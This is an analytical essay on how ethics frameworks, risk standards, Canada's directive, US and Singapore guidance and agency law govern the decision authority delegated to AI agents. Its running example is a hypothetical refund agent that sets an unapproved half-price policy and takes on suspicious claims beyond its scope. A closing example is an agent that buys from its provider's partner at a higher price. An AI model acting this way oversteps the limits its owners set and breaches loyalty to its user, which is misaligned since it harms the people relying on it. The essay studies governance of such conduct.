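The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights, is transparent and safe, and has someone accountable for it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN agency's member states adopted in 2021, covers similar principles in more detail and asks governments to introduce ethical impact assessments. Neither text binds companies directly. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for building such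 values into a particular system.

### From a principle to a test

Suppose the retailer follows IEEE 7000 for its refund agent. The team first describes how the retailer will use the agent and whom it will affect, including customers who write poor English. It then asks those customers, or people who can speak for them, which values are at stake, and ranks the values they name. If fairness ranks first, the team might write a requirement that customers with equally valid claims have the same chance of a refund however well they write. To give developers something they can measure, the team adds that the share of valid claims the agent pays must not differ by more than 2 percentage points between fluent and less fluent writers.

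To assess the agent, staff take 1,000 valid claims from each group and find that it paid 96% of those in fluent English and 95% of the rest. The gap is one point, with a margin of error (at 95% confidence) of:

*1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points*

The true gap could therefore be as large as 2.8 points, and the retailer can't yet be confident that the agent meets the requirement. If staff found the same rates in 5,000 claims from each group, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points and the agent would pass.

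The same steps apply to other principles. Transparency might become a notice telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system, and explainability might become a reason given with every refusal.

### A fair policy that nobody chose

Suppose customers return headphones that they bought in a shop, opened and didn't like. The retailer's rule allows refunds of up to £200 within 30 days but doesn't mention opened goods. The agent decides to refund half the price, because opened headphones resell for about half price. It treats every customer the same, tells them that an AI system made the decision, and gives the true reason. If 50 customers a day each return a £60 pair, they get back a total of £1,500 a day less than they paid.

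An ethics assessor could reasonably pass all of this. Yet the agent has set the retailer's policy on opened goods, which is a commercial choice between pleasing customers and recovering costs. A commercial director might have chosen full refunds or none, and either policy could be as fair as refunding half. Fairness rules out some policies but leaves many open, so someone with authority has to choose among them.

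Explainability helps, because a manager who reads the agent's reasons will discover the half-price rule. The OECD principle of accountability adds little here. It makes organisations accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles, and the headphone rule satisfies both requirements. The IEEE 7000 process could have prevented the problem if someone had raised the value of keeping to published terms and the team had turned it into a ban on new refund rules. Whether that happens depends on who takes part, since a team can follow the standard faithfully without anyone raising the subject.

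### Whether principles change decisions

An early experiment found that reading a code of ethics had no measurable effect on how students or professional software developers answered questions about ethical problems at work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short descriptions of such problems and asked some of them to consider the code of the ACM, a professional body for computing.

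This is a good reason not to rely on handing developers a document. It is weaker evidence about frameworks that require a system to pass an assessment before it goes live, because the participants answered questions about hypothetical cases and had no procedure to follow.

A more recent proposal builds ethics into the software release process. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that existing instruments, including IEEE's 7000 series of standards, often lack controls that an organisation can enforce from start to finish. It proposes a set of gates at each of four stages, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. A metric gate checks performance and safety against numerical thresholds, a governance gate checks legal and procedural requirements, and an "eco gate" checks carbon and water use. Each gate has a defined trigger and a route for escalating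 problems, and a system that fails may have to return to an earlier version.

Such a gate would block any monthly retraining that widened the refund agent's fairness gap beyond 2 points before it reached customers. How well the gates work is still unknown. Catapang has published a plan for testing them, with success criteria fixed in advance, but no results. The headphone rule would pass every gate unless someone had added a check for new policies.

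### Life-and-death decisions

UNESCO's Recommendation states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This limit would apply even to a system that made fewer mistakes than doctors. The Recommendation also calls for a person to make the final determination when a decision is hard or impossible to reverse. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts some fully automated decisions by law.

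The same passage of the Recommendation states that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". Few other ethics texts so plainly treat delegation as a decision in its own right. The passage doesn't specify which humans decide, so a junior developer who connected an agent to a payment system could claim to satisfy it.

The limit is also hard to apply in borderline cases. A hospital would have little doubt that it covers switching off a ventilator, but an ambulance service might regard software that ranks emergency calls as a scheduling tool, even though a patient ranked too low could die waiting. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions but don't specify who may grant them.

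### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal government has gone furthest in turning principles into rules about who decides. In the legal article *Directive*, Mabkhout (2026) traces the Directive on Automated Decision-Making to a 2017 white paper in which Michael Karlin, a government employee, set out seven principles for the use of AI. The directive took effect in April 2019 and binds the departments it covers.

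Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not apply to the tax agency because of the law that created that agency. The directive covers any software that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or may enter Canada, even if an official has the final say. Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, is exempt.

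Before putting a system into use, a department has to complete an online questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover matters such as the data the system uses and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The score, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

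| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person |

The level also affects who must approve the system. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needed approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Levels I and II needed no such approval. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping both approvals and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II.

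Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Mabkhout explains that the amended directive requires departments to approve and publish the final assessment before any system goes live, whatever its level.

Suppose a department wants software to approve or refuse applications for a home-heating grant, and the department's answers add up to 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III, where an official has to make every final decision. But the tool deducts 15% from the risk score if a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points. If the department earns 62 of them, the score drops to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level II and allows the software to refuse applicants on its own.

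Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consultation, reliable data, audit trails, privacy protection and a way to appeal. Allowing more automation where these are in place is reasonable, since a wrong refusal does less harm if the applicant can easily get it overturned. But the department scores itself, and its answers can decide whether a person has to be involved. The Government of Canada also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower a system's level.

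The directive comes closer to governing authority in two other ways. The questionnaire includes a question about whether a project needs new legal or policy authority, and government lawyers help confirm that the program has the powers it needs. A department also has to update its assessment when a system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's examples of significant changes include better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients and use for a different service. Retraining doesn't count unless it significantly affects what the system can do or how it functions. The refund agent's update would be a borderline case, because the agent passed fewer requests to staff afterwards but its tools and customers stayed the same.

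### Evidence on compliance

In 2026, seven years after the directive took effect, Mabkhout found that departments had published only 32 assessments. By comparison, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions.

The 8% figure is not a compliance rate, because the figures don't include a count of the systems that should have an assessment. The register includes early research and trials, which the directive doesn't cover, and many of the working systems may have no part in administrative decisions. Some may also date from before April 2020, and older systems are exempt until a department significantly changes them.

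Even so, 32 is low for 97 institutions, and progress has been slow. The count was 18 when The Conversation published *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, before the 2025 amendments. The government evidently saw a problem too, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 consultation slides, *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, included plans to increase and verify compliance.

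Mabkhout suggests that the directive's status as an internal government rule has contributed to the delay. The Treasury Board must approve departments' funding, so it has a powerful way to enforce the directive if it chooses to. People affected by a decision have less power, because the directive requires departments to tell them how to challenge the decision but does not itself create a concrete remedy.

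### Ethics frameworks and the coverage test

Canada's directive needs its own column because it requires much more than the other three texts.

| Question | OECD, UNESCO and IEEE 7000 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | Partly: someone must answer for the system, but nobody has to record who let it decide | Yes: the department must approve the assessment, which also covers legal authority |
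| Over which decisions? | Partly: IEEE 7000 requires a description of the intended use | Yes: the assessment describes the decision and the system's part in it |
| Within what limits? | Partly: UNESCO rules out life-and-death decisions | Partly: the level limits automation, but not the sums or number of cases |
| When must a case go to a person? | Partly: UNESCO wants a person to settle irreversible decisions | Partly: always at Levels III and IV, with no rule for unusual cases below that |
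| Which changes void the grant? | No | Partly: significant changes require a new assessment, but the department judges which are significant |
| Who can withdraw it? | Partly: the OECD wants a way to override or shut down harmful systems, but doesn't specify who may use it | Partly: the Treasury Board can penalise departments, but no one has a stated duty to suspend a system |

I think the directive's strongest answers come from administrative law and the civil service hierarchy, which already determine what each official may decide. I therefore doubt that the right-hand column proves an ethics framework can govern authority, though someone who thinks existing frameworks are enough could read it that way.

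The monitoring rules require a department to check a system's results against the legislation behind its program, so the department might well catch software that applied an eligibility rule not found in that legislation. A retailer has no such legislation behind its refunds, so it would have to write down what its agent may decide before it could make a similar check.

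## How far AI risk management frameworks reach

An AI risk management framework requires an organisation to consider whether an AI system should go into use at all. This step is closer to a grant of authority than anything in an access policy, a control chart or a fairness test.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, is a standard for managing AI across a whole organisation, and auditors certify organisations against it. The EU AI Act is binding law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the three and concludes that the first covers how to manage AI risk, the second how an organisation should govern AI, and the third what the law requires. A less well-known text, ISO/IEC 38507, advises boards and other governing bodies on their duties when an organisation uses AI.

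### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST groups its advice under four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each with numbered outcomes. The retailer's refund agent passed fewer suspicious requests to staff after an update. Suppose the retailer applies the four functions to that update.

Under Govern, the retailer documents who manages AI risk, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about deployment risks. Under Map, a team records what the agent is for, which tasks it will support, how people will oversee it and how much risk the retailer will tolerate. Under Measure, the retailer tests the agent before release and monitors it afterwards. Under Manage, someone decides whether deployment should go ahead, and the retailer plans how to handle incidents and changes.

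Say that wrongly paid refunds already cost the retailer £960 a day, or 12 refunds at £80 each, and that it will tolerate losses of up to £2,000. The update gives the agent 160 more requests a day to settle, all of which it would previously have treated as suspicious. If 5% of them are false claims, the extra loss is:

*160 × 0.05 × £80 = £640 a day*

Total losses rise to £1,600 a day, which is still within the tolerance. The retailer saves £320 a day on checking, so the update leaves it £320 a day worse off. A risk team could follow the AI RMF and accept that loss. It would have measured the harm and compared it with a documented tolerance, but nobody would have had to decide whether software should settle suspicious claims. The head of fraud might have insisted that staff settle them, whatever the average loss.

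The AI RMF governs an agent's authority only if someone thinks to list "the agent decides things nobody approved" as a risk. A risk manager could argue that a competent team would have listed it under the framework's Map function. This is probably the best argument that the AI RMF already governs authority, since almost any failure of governance can be listed as a risk. But a team that listed fraud, bias and outages could reasonably believe it had finished.

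The framework's guidance on stopping a system is much firmer. Outcome MANAGE 2.4 calls for assigned responsibilities and working mechanisms to override or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The retailer would therefore have to name someone who can switch the agent off.

### ISO's standards for managers and boards

ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements and an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a Statement of Applicability. Top management has to assign responsibilities and authorities for running the management system, but it assigns them to people, not AI systems.

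The control on intended use applies more directly to the agent, because it requires an organisation to use each AI system in line with its intended uses and documentation. The agent's habit of refunding half the price of opened headphones complies if the retailer's documentation describes the agent as "handling refund requests", but breaches the control if the documentation reads "pays refunds under our published terms, up to £200 each". ISO/IEC 42001 would help to enforce a written grant of authority, but it doesn't require the retailer to write one.

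The standard also requires new risk and impact assessments when an organisation plans significant changes. The retailer judges whether the update counts as significant. An auditor might never review that judgement, because certification covers the organisation's processes and not each version of each system. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. A system retrained monthly would therefore go through 12 rounds of retraining between audits.

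ISO/IEC 38507, published in 2022, is written for a company's governing body, where its authority starts. Its central advice is that the governing body remains accountable for the organisation's use of AI, including decisions that AI makes, and it treats decision-making as a subject for board policy. The board is the right level to decide how much a company will delegate. But the standard is guidance that companies cannot be certified against, and a board could follow it by adopting a general policy that does not mention refunds. Someone lower down would still have to turn that policy into limits for a particular agent.

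### The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by intended purpose. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and the rest are largely unregulated.

A refund agent would probably have to tell customers that it is AI, and the Act would require little else. An agent able to pay out £95,000 in a day is not high-risk, because the sums involved make no difference, whereas software that scores people for small loans normally is, even if a loan officer makes every final decision. The high-risk list is based on the subject of a decision and its possible effect on people's rights and safety, so it is a poor guide to how much authority a system has.

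Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a risk management system throughout their life. Other articles cover data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The company that lets the system make decisions is usually the deployer, which has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system could do all this without recording who decided that the system may refuse applicants.

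These duties are also not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Dhiman warns against treating the frameworks as interchangeable. An ISO certificate does not establish compliance with the Act, and a system can be legally high-risk even if its owner measures only a modest risk using NIST's methods. Dhiman recommends recording the result under each framework separately, so that a low measured risk is never treated as grounds for ignoring a legal duty. By the same reasoning, approving a system's risk shouldn't count as approving its authority to make decisions.

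### Explicit, implied and absent answers

In the table below, an answer is explicit if the text calls for it. It is implied if an organisation would normally settle the question while meeting another requirement, and absent if the organisation could do everything in the text without considering the question.

| Question | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 38507 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
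|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | Implied: executives take responsibility for deployment risks | Implied: managers assign roles for AI | Implied: the board stays accountable for AI decisions | Absent: duties fall on companies, not on whoever let the system decide |
| Over which decisions? | Implied: documented tasks and scope | Implied: documented intended use | Implied: board policy on decision-making | Implied: an intended purpose, which the provider sets |
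| Within what limits? | Absent: a tolerance for harm only | Absent: criteria for acceptable risk only | Absent: an appetite for risk only | Absent: bans on some uses, with no cap on what other systems may commit |
| When must a case go to a person? | Implied: a process for human oversight | Implied: guidance on human reviewers | Implied: oversight, with no triggers | Implied: people must be able to intervene, with no rule on when |
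| Which changes void the grant? | Implied: a plan for managing change | Implied: new assessments after significant changes | Absent: continuing oversight, not tied to particular changes | Implied: a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Who can withdraw it? | Explicit: assigned responsibility for deactivation | Implied: correction of failures, which may mean switching off | Implied: the board can change its policy | Explicit: deployers must suspend a risky system, and authorities can order its withdrawal |

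Only two of the 24 answers are explicit, and both concern stopping a system that has gone wrong. Six answers are absent, including all of those in the row on limits. Risk frameworks set limits on harm, such as an acceptable error rate or loss, but don't limit what a system may commit on its owner's behalf.

The 16 implied answers can support either side of the disagreement over whether existing frameworks suffice. A careful organisation following any of these texts would produce most of a grant of authority, so someone who thinks the frameworks suffice can fairly call the remaining work a matter of diligence. But a less careful organisation could pass an ISO audit with a vague description of intended use and no named person responsible for the delegation.

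### Five gaps and the CGI case

Buiting holds that the problem is structural, and would remain even in an organisation that took its frameworks seriously. The master's thesis identifies five gaps:

1. Nobody states what a system may decide, so its authority lies in technical design and workflow settings.
2. A change in authority doesn't trigger a review, because reviews follow the stages of a project.
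3. Nobody separates changes that stay within the approved scope from changes that extend it.
4. Once a system is in use, no process exists for deciding again whether it should keep its authority.
5. Many people share responsibility for the system, and none of them owns its authority from start to finish.

The gaps compound one another. If the retailer never stated that staff should settle suspicious claims, a reviewer has nothing to compare the update with and no reason to call for a new decision. Several more small updates could follow until the agent was settling every request, and the retailer would then struggle to name a person who had allowed it.

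Buiting derived the gaps from published research and from a study of the IT services company CGI, mainly its Dutch business. Thirteen practitioners took part in 11 interview sessions, and Buiting also examined internal documents and tools. Besides its risk matrix and responsible-AI framework, CGI had guidance for each stage of a system's life and an exchange for sharing templates. Three problems recurred in the interviews:

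- Many staff did not know which tools existed or could not easily get at them, and relied on colleagues and Teams channels instead.
- Those who used the risk matrix found it a helpful start, but it did not settle what a system should be allowed to do or when it should escalate.
- Governance was concentrated before launch, although developers usually went on extending systems as new needs appeared.

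The lack of awareness weakens the structural argument. If staff don't use a framework, it may fail to control authority because they weren't trained to use it, and CGI's maturity on paper is then weaker evidence than Buiting suggests. The experience with the risk matrix is better evidence, because people used the tool and still had to settle the system's authority by local judgement. It also fits the table, which only implies answers to the questions about scope and escalation.

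A study of one company cannot show how common the gaps are, and Buiting presents them as propositions for others to test. The method also made the interviews more likely to confirm the diagnosis, because Buiting drew six themes from an early version of it and then looked for those themes in the transcripts. Buiting acknowledges this, and also that most of the systems interviewees described were still being extended and were not yet highly autonomous. The fourth gap in particular is therefore partly a prediction.

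### Independent mappings of the frameworks

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides AI risks into categories and checks how closely 18 existing frameworks match each one. Its published comparison covers eight categories, including agentic AI.

Five of the 18 frameworks match that category closely. The AI RMF and the EU AI Act match it only weakly, and the other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001, don't match it at all. For bias and fairness, 12 frameworks match closely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly agents became common, in about 18 months, while regulators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be partial, and that auditors should add a framework written for agents.

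This supports Buiting less directly than it seems to. The category concerns what can go wrong with agents, such as misuse of tools or one agent's failure spreading to others. A framework could cover all of that without requiring anyone to record what an agent may decide. The comparison also has a governance category, which includes accountability and decision rights, where ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act are all rated as close matches. A defender of existing frameworks could cite that row, but it doesn't establish that any of the three covers decision rights in particular, because a single close match anywhere in a category earns the rating. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, an audit firm, and the categories are the firm's own.

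Dhiman maps the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act onto eight shared subjects. Delegated authority is not a separate subject but is split across accountability, human oversight and monitoring. If an organisation gave each subject to a different team, three teams could each handle part of an agent's authority. Dhiman also finds that all three frameworks deal only partially with agents. The comparison is based on reading documents rather than testing in organisations. Outside CGI, most of the case for a gap has the same basis.

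### American bank guidance that leaves agents out

US bank regulators have excluded AI agents from a risk framework. From 2011, guidance called SR 11-7 advised banks on managing the risks of the models they use. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, places generative and agentic AI outside the new guidance's scope as "novel and rapidly evolving".

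The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, and it excludes fixed rules that are not based on such theory. Suppose three banks refuse loans automatically. The first uses a statistical model, the second uses a rule against lending to anyone who missed a payment last year, and the third uses an AI agent that reads each application. The guidance covers only the statistical model, although all three banks have delegated the same decision.

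Banks still have to govern the systems that the guidance omits. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the guidance says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any system outside the scope. This leaves the substance of those controls to each bank, which American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC says that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it.

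The exclusion matters more if banks use agents for more than minor work. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report as saying that banks may consider expanding their use of agentic AI to "material financial decisions".

In April the three agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC's request mentions agentic AI but mainly concerns how to examine technology risks.

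Bank examiners are already asking how AI systems' authority is limited. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, described a central concern that AI systems could exceed what they are supposed to do or access. By October, regulators wanted to know what stops AI agents from exceeding their authority and how a bank can shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

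On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Its 16 topics fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that purpose covers a system's authorised uses, boundaries and escalations, and changes that make its scope drift. Oversight covers who is accountable for the system, and resilience covers how the bank would contain a failure. An examiner who went through these topics would raise nearly every question in the coverage test.

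The framework also ranks uses by what a system can do. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may rank above a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives an illustrative four-tier scale, with real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. The scale gives delegation more weight than the EU's list does, because it scores autonomy and how easily a bank can reverse a decision.

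It also deals with change more directly than the April guidance. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes its warning that a single validation may not be enough when updates, new prompts or outside suppliers change how a system behaves. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a supplier might add an agent to software a bank already uses without changing the contract. The bank would then have an agent acting in its systems without having decided to give it any authority.

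Still, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to treat AI as part of the risks banks already manage, not as a separate category, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. This is in effect a middle position, because the OCC has examiners look at authority within the existing risk categories. Banks may well prepare answers because an examiner could raise the subject, though none has to write a grant of authority.

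### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore offers the best example of extending AI risk management to authority. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the framework's four parts, which the retailer could apply to its refund agent as follows.

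Under the framework, an organisation first assesses and bounds the risks by choosing suitable uses for an agent and limiting its powers, including its access to tools and data. The retailer might confine the agent to refunds on unopened goods, cap each refund at £200, and bar it from issuing store credit. This goes further than the four frameworks in the table, none of which calls for limits on what a system may commit. But limiting only the agent's access to tools and data would not define its authority.

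Under the part on human accountability, organisations allocate responsibility to people and set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The retailer could make its customer service manager answerable for the agent and send any request above £200 to her staff. The May update also separates the responsibilities of companies that provide the platform from those of companies that build systems on it. This separation would help if the retailer had bought its agent and a supplier's update caused the losses.

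Technical controls come next, from design to deployment. The May update distinguishes controls built into a system's structure or written as rules from controls that depend on a model or its prompt. It also recommends change management to keep small modifications from having larger effects as systems grow more complex.

The last part concerns the people who use agents or work alongside them. The update warns that staff may lose basic skills once agents take over entry-level work, and may then be unable to do the job when an agent fails. This affects whether an organisation can withdraw an agent's authority in practice. The retailer's customer service manager may have the authority to stop the agent, but she will hesitate if nobody remembers how to assess a refund.

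The framework largely closes the first of Buiting's five gaps, on stating what a system may do, and the fifth, on ownership. It does less to close the gaps that concern change. Baker McKenzie describes its change management advice as aiming to prevent small modifications from causing wider damage. The refund agent's update caused no such damage, so a team could approve it under the framework, as under ITIL, without asking whether the agent should keep its authority.

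Companies and government agencies contributed case studies of how they applied the recommendations. These are useful evidence that organisations can follow them, but weaker evidence that following them prevents harm, because organisations rarely volunteer their failures.

Singapore's framework would also work well alongside ISO/IEC 42001. The retailer could include the agent's limits, checkpoints and owner in the documentation of its intended use, and the ISO control would require the retailer to use the agent as documented. Auditors could check the agent's use against that documentation, and the retailer would not need a separate system for governing authority. It would still need its own rule on which updates end the agent's approval.

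## Who may delegate a decision and who answers for it

A retailer that follows Singapore's framework names a manager who answers for its refund agent, but it may still not know whether that manager was entitled to hand refunds over to software, or whether it has to honour a promise the agent had no authority to make. These are legal questions, and the rules that apply are much older than AI. They come from agency law, which covers people who act for others, mostly in business, and administrative law, which covers public bodies, whose powers come mainly from legislation.

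### How an agent binds a principal

In agency law, a principal is the person or company that an agent acts for. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes three main ways an agent's act can bind the principal. English law is broadly similar.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, in words or by implication. If the retailer employs a human clerk to pay refunds of up to £200, the clerk has actual authority to refund £190 for a coat.

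Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led other people to believe. Suppose the clerk promises a customer a £450 refund. The retailer put the clerk behind a desk marked "Refunds", and the customer has never heard of the £200 limit. The promise binds the retailer if she reasonably believes the clerk can agree to £450 and the retailer's own conduct led her to believe it. A sign stating that a manager must approve refunds above £200 would normally defeat her claim.

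Ratification is approval after the event. If the manager learns of the £450 promise, knows the important facts and decides to honour it, the promise counts in law as authorised from the start. A principal can also ratify by conduct, such as keeping the benefit of a deal, but cannot accept the favourable terms and reject the rest.

A written limit therefore protects the retailer less than it seems to. It determines what the retailer permits the clerk to do, but the retailer may still owe money to customers who could not have known about it. An employee can also gain authority without anyone recording a decision, much as Buiting describes for AI systems. If the clerk started adding £15 goodwill payments, and the manager saw them in the accounts every week without objecting, the clerk could reasonably conclude that she approved.

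### Why software is not a legal agent

A legal agent must be a person or an organisation with legal personality, because agents agree to act for the principal, owe the principal loyalty, and may have to pay if they exceed their authority. Software can't agree to anything in the legal sense and has no money of its own. The *Restatement* therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

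Contracts made by software still bind the people who use it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform's operator had reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the contracts were void for mistake. It considered what the programmer had known, because the program itself could not know anything, and held the operator to the contracts.

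### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a customer service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied in time. The airline refused the claim because another page of its website excluded claims made after the trip.

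Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fares with taxes and charges.

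The tribunal decided the Air Canada case as negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had not done so. *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion article in International Business Times Australia by a former trial lawyer, instead presents the ruling as an example of agency law's maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally. The outcome is consistent with that maxim.

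The legal basis would matter in a closer case, such as one where an airline had tested its chatbot thoroughly. That airline might have a defence to a claim of negligence. It would have none if a court applied apparent authority to software, because a principal's promise is binding however careful the principal was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much care is enough. The tribunal's decision also binds only the two parties. Even so, a court would have little reason to reach the opposite result, which would let any company automate its replies to customers and so escape responsibility for them.

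### Andon Labs' AI-run shop

Moffatt's chatbot only gave information, but Andon Labs, a safety startup, gave an AI agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco to run. The company provided $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told Luna to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The founders still had to sign the lease, Moneywise reports.

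Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Andon Labs then became the legal employer of these workers, who had guaranteed pay and full legal protections, as Fortune (2026) also describes.

If Luna were a person, Andon Labs' decision to employ the people Luna had chosen would look like ratification. Ratification might not be needed, since an instruction to open a shop probably implies authority to hire staff. Because Luna is software, neither ratification nor implied authority strictly applies, and the workers have an employer because Andon Labs accepted that role. The practical result is still the same, since a company must pay their wages and they can sue it.

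Luna did not consistently disclose that it was an AI unless someone asked, so applicants could not always tell whom they were dealing with. An applicant who thought the caller was a human manager hiring for a real shop would have had good reason to believe the offer was genuine. The legal doctrine of apparent authority protects that kind of belief when the manager is human.

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Luna had become the first AI to fire a human worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Luna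 "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision.

The dismissal was therefore a recommendation that people acted on. The job offers were much closer to delegated decisions, although they attracted less attention. Andon Labs says it arranged the employment this way so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

The shop also shows what can happen when only the software has authority. Two doctors tried to buy mugs there in June while Luna was offline. The human employee could not accept any form of payment because no one had authorised it, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails.

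An AI agent that hires people is harder to hold to account than a company with a lease and a payroll. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them, although no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. A court would probably look for whoever set up the agent. A worker owed $50 might never find that person, or might find that they are in another country.

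### Loyalty to the wrong company

Agency law also requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Checking the purchase against the user's limit would not reveal the problem, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

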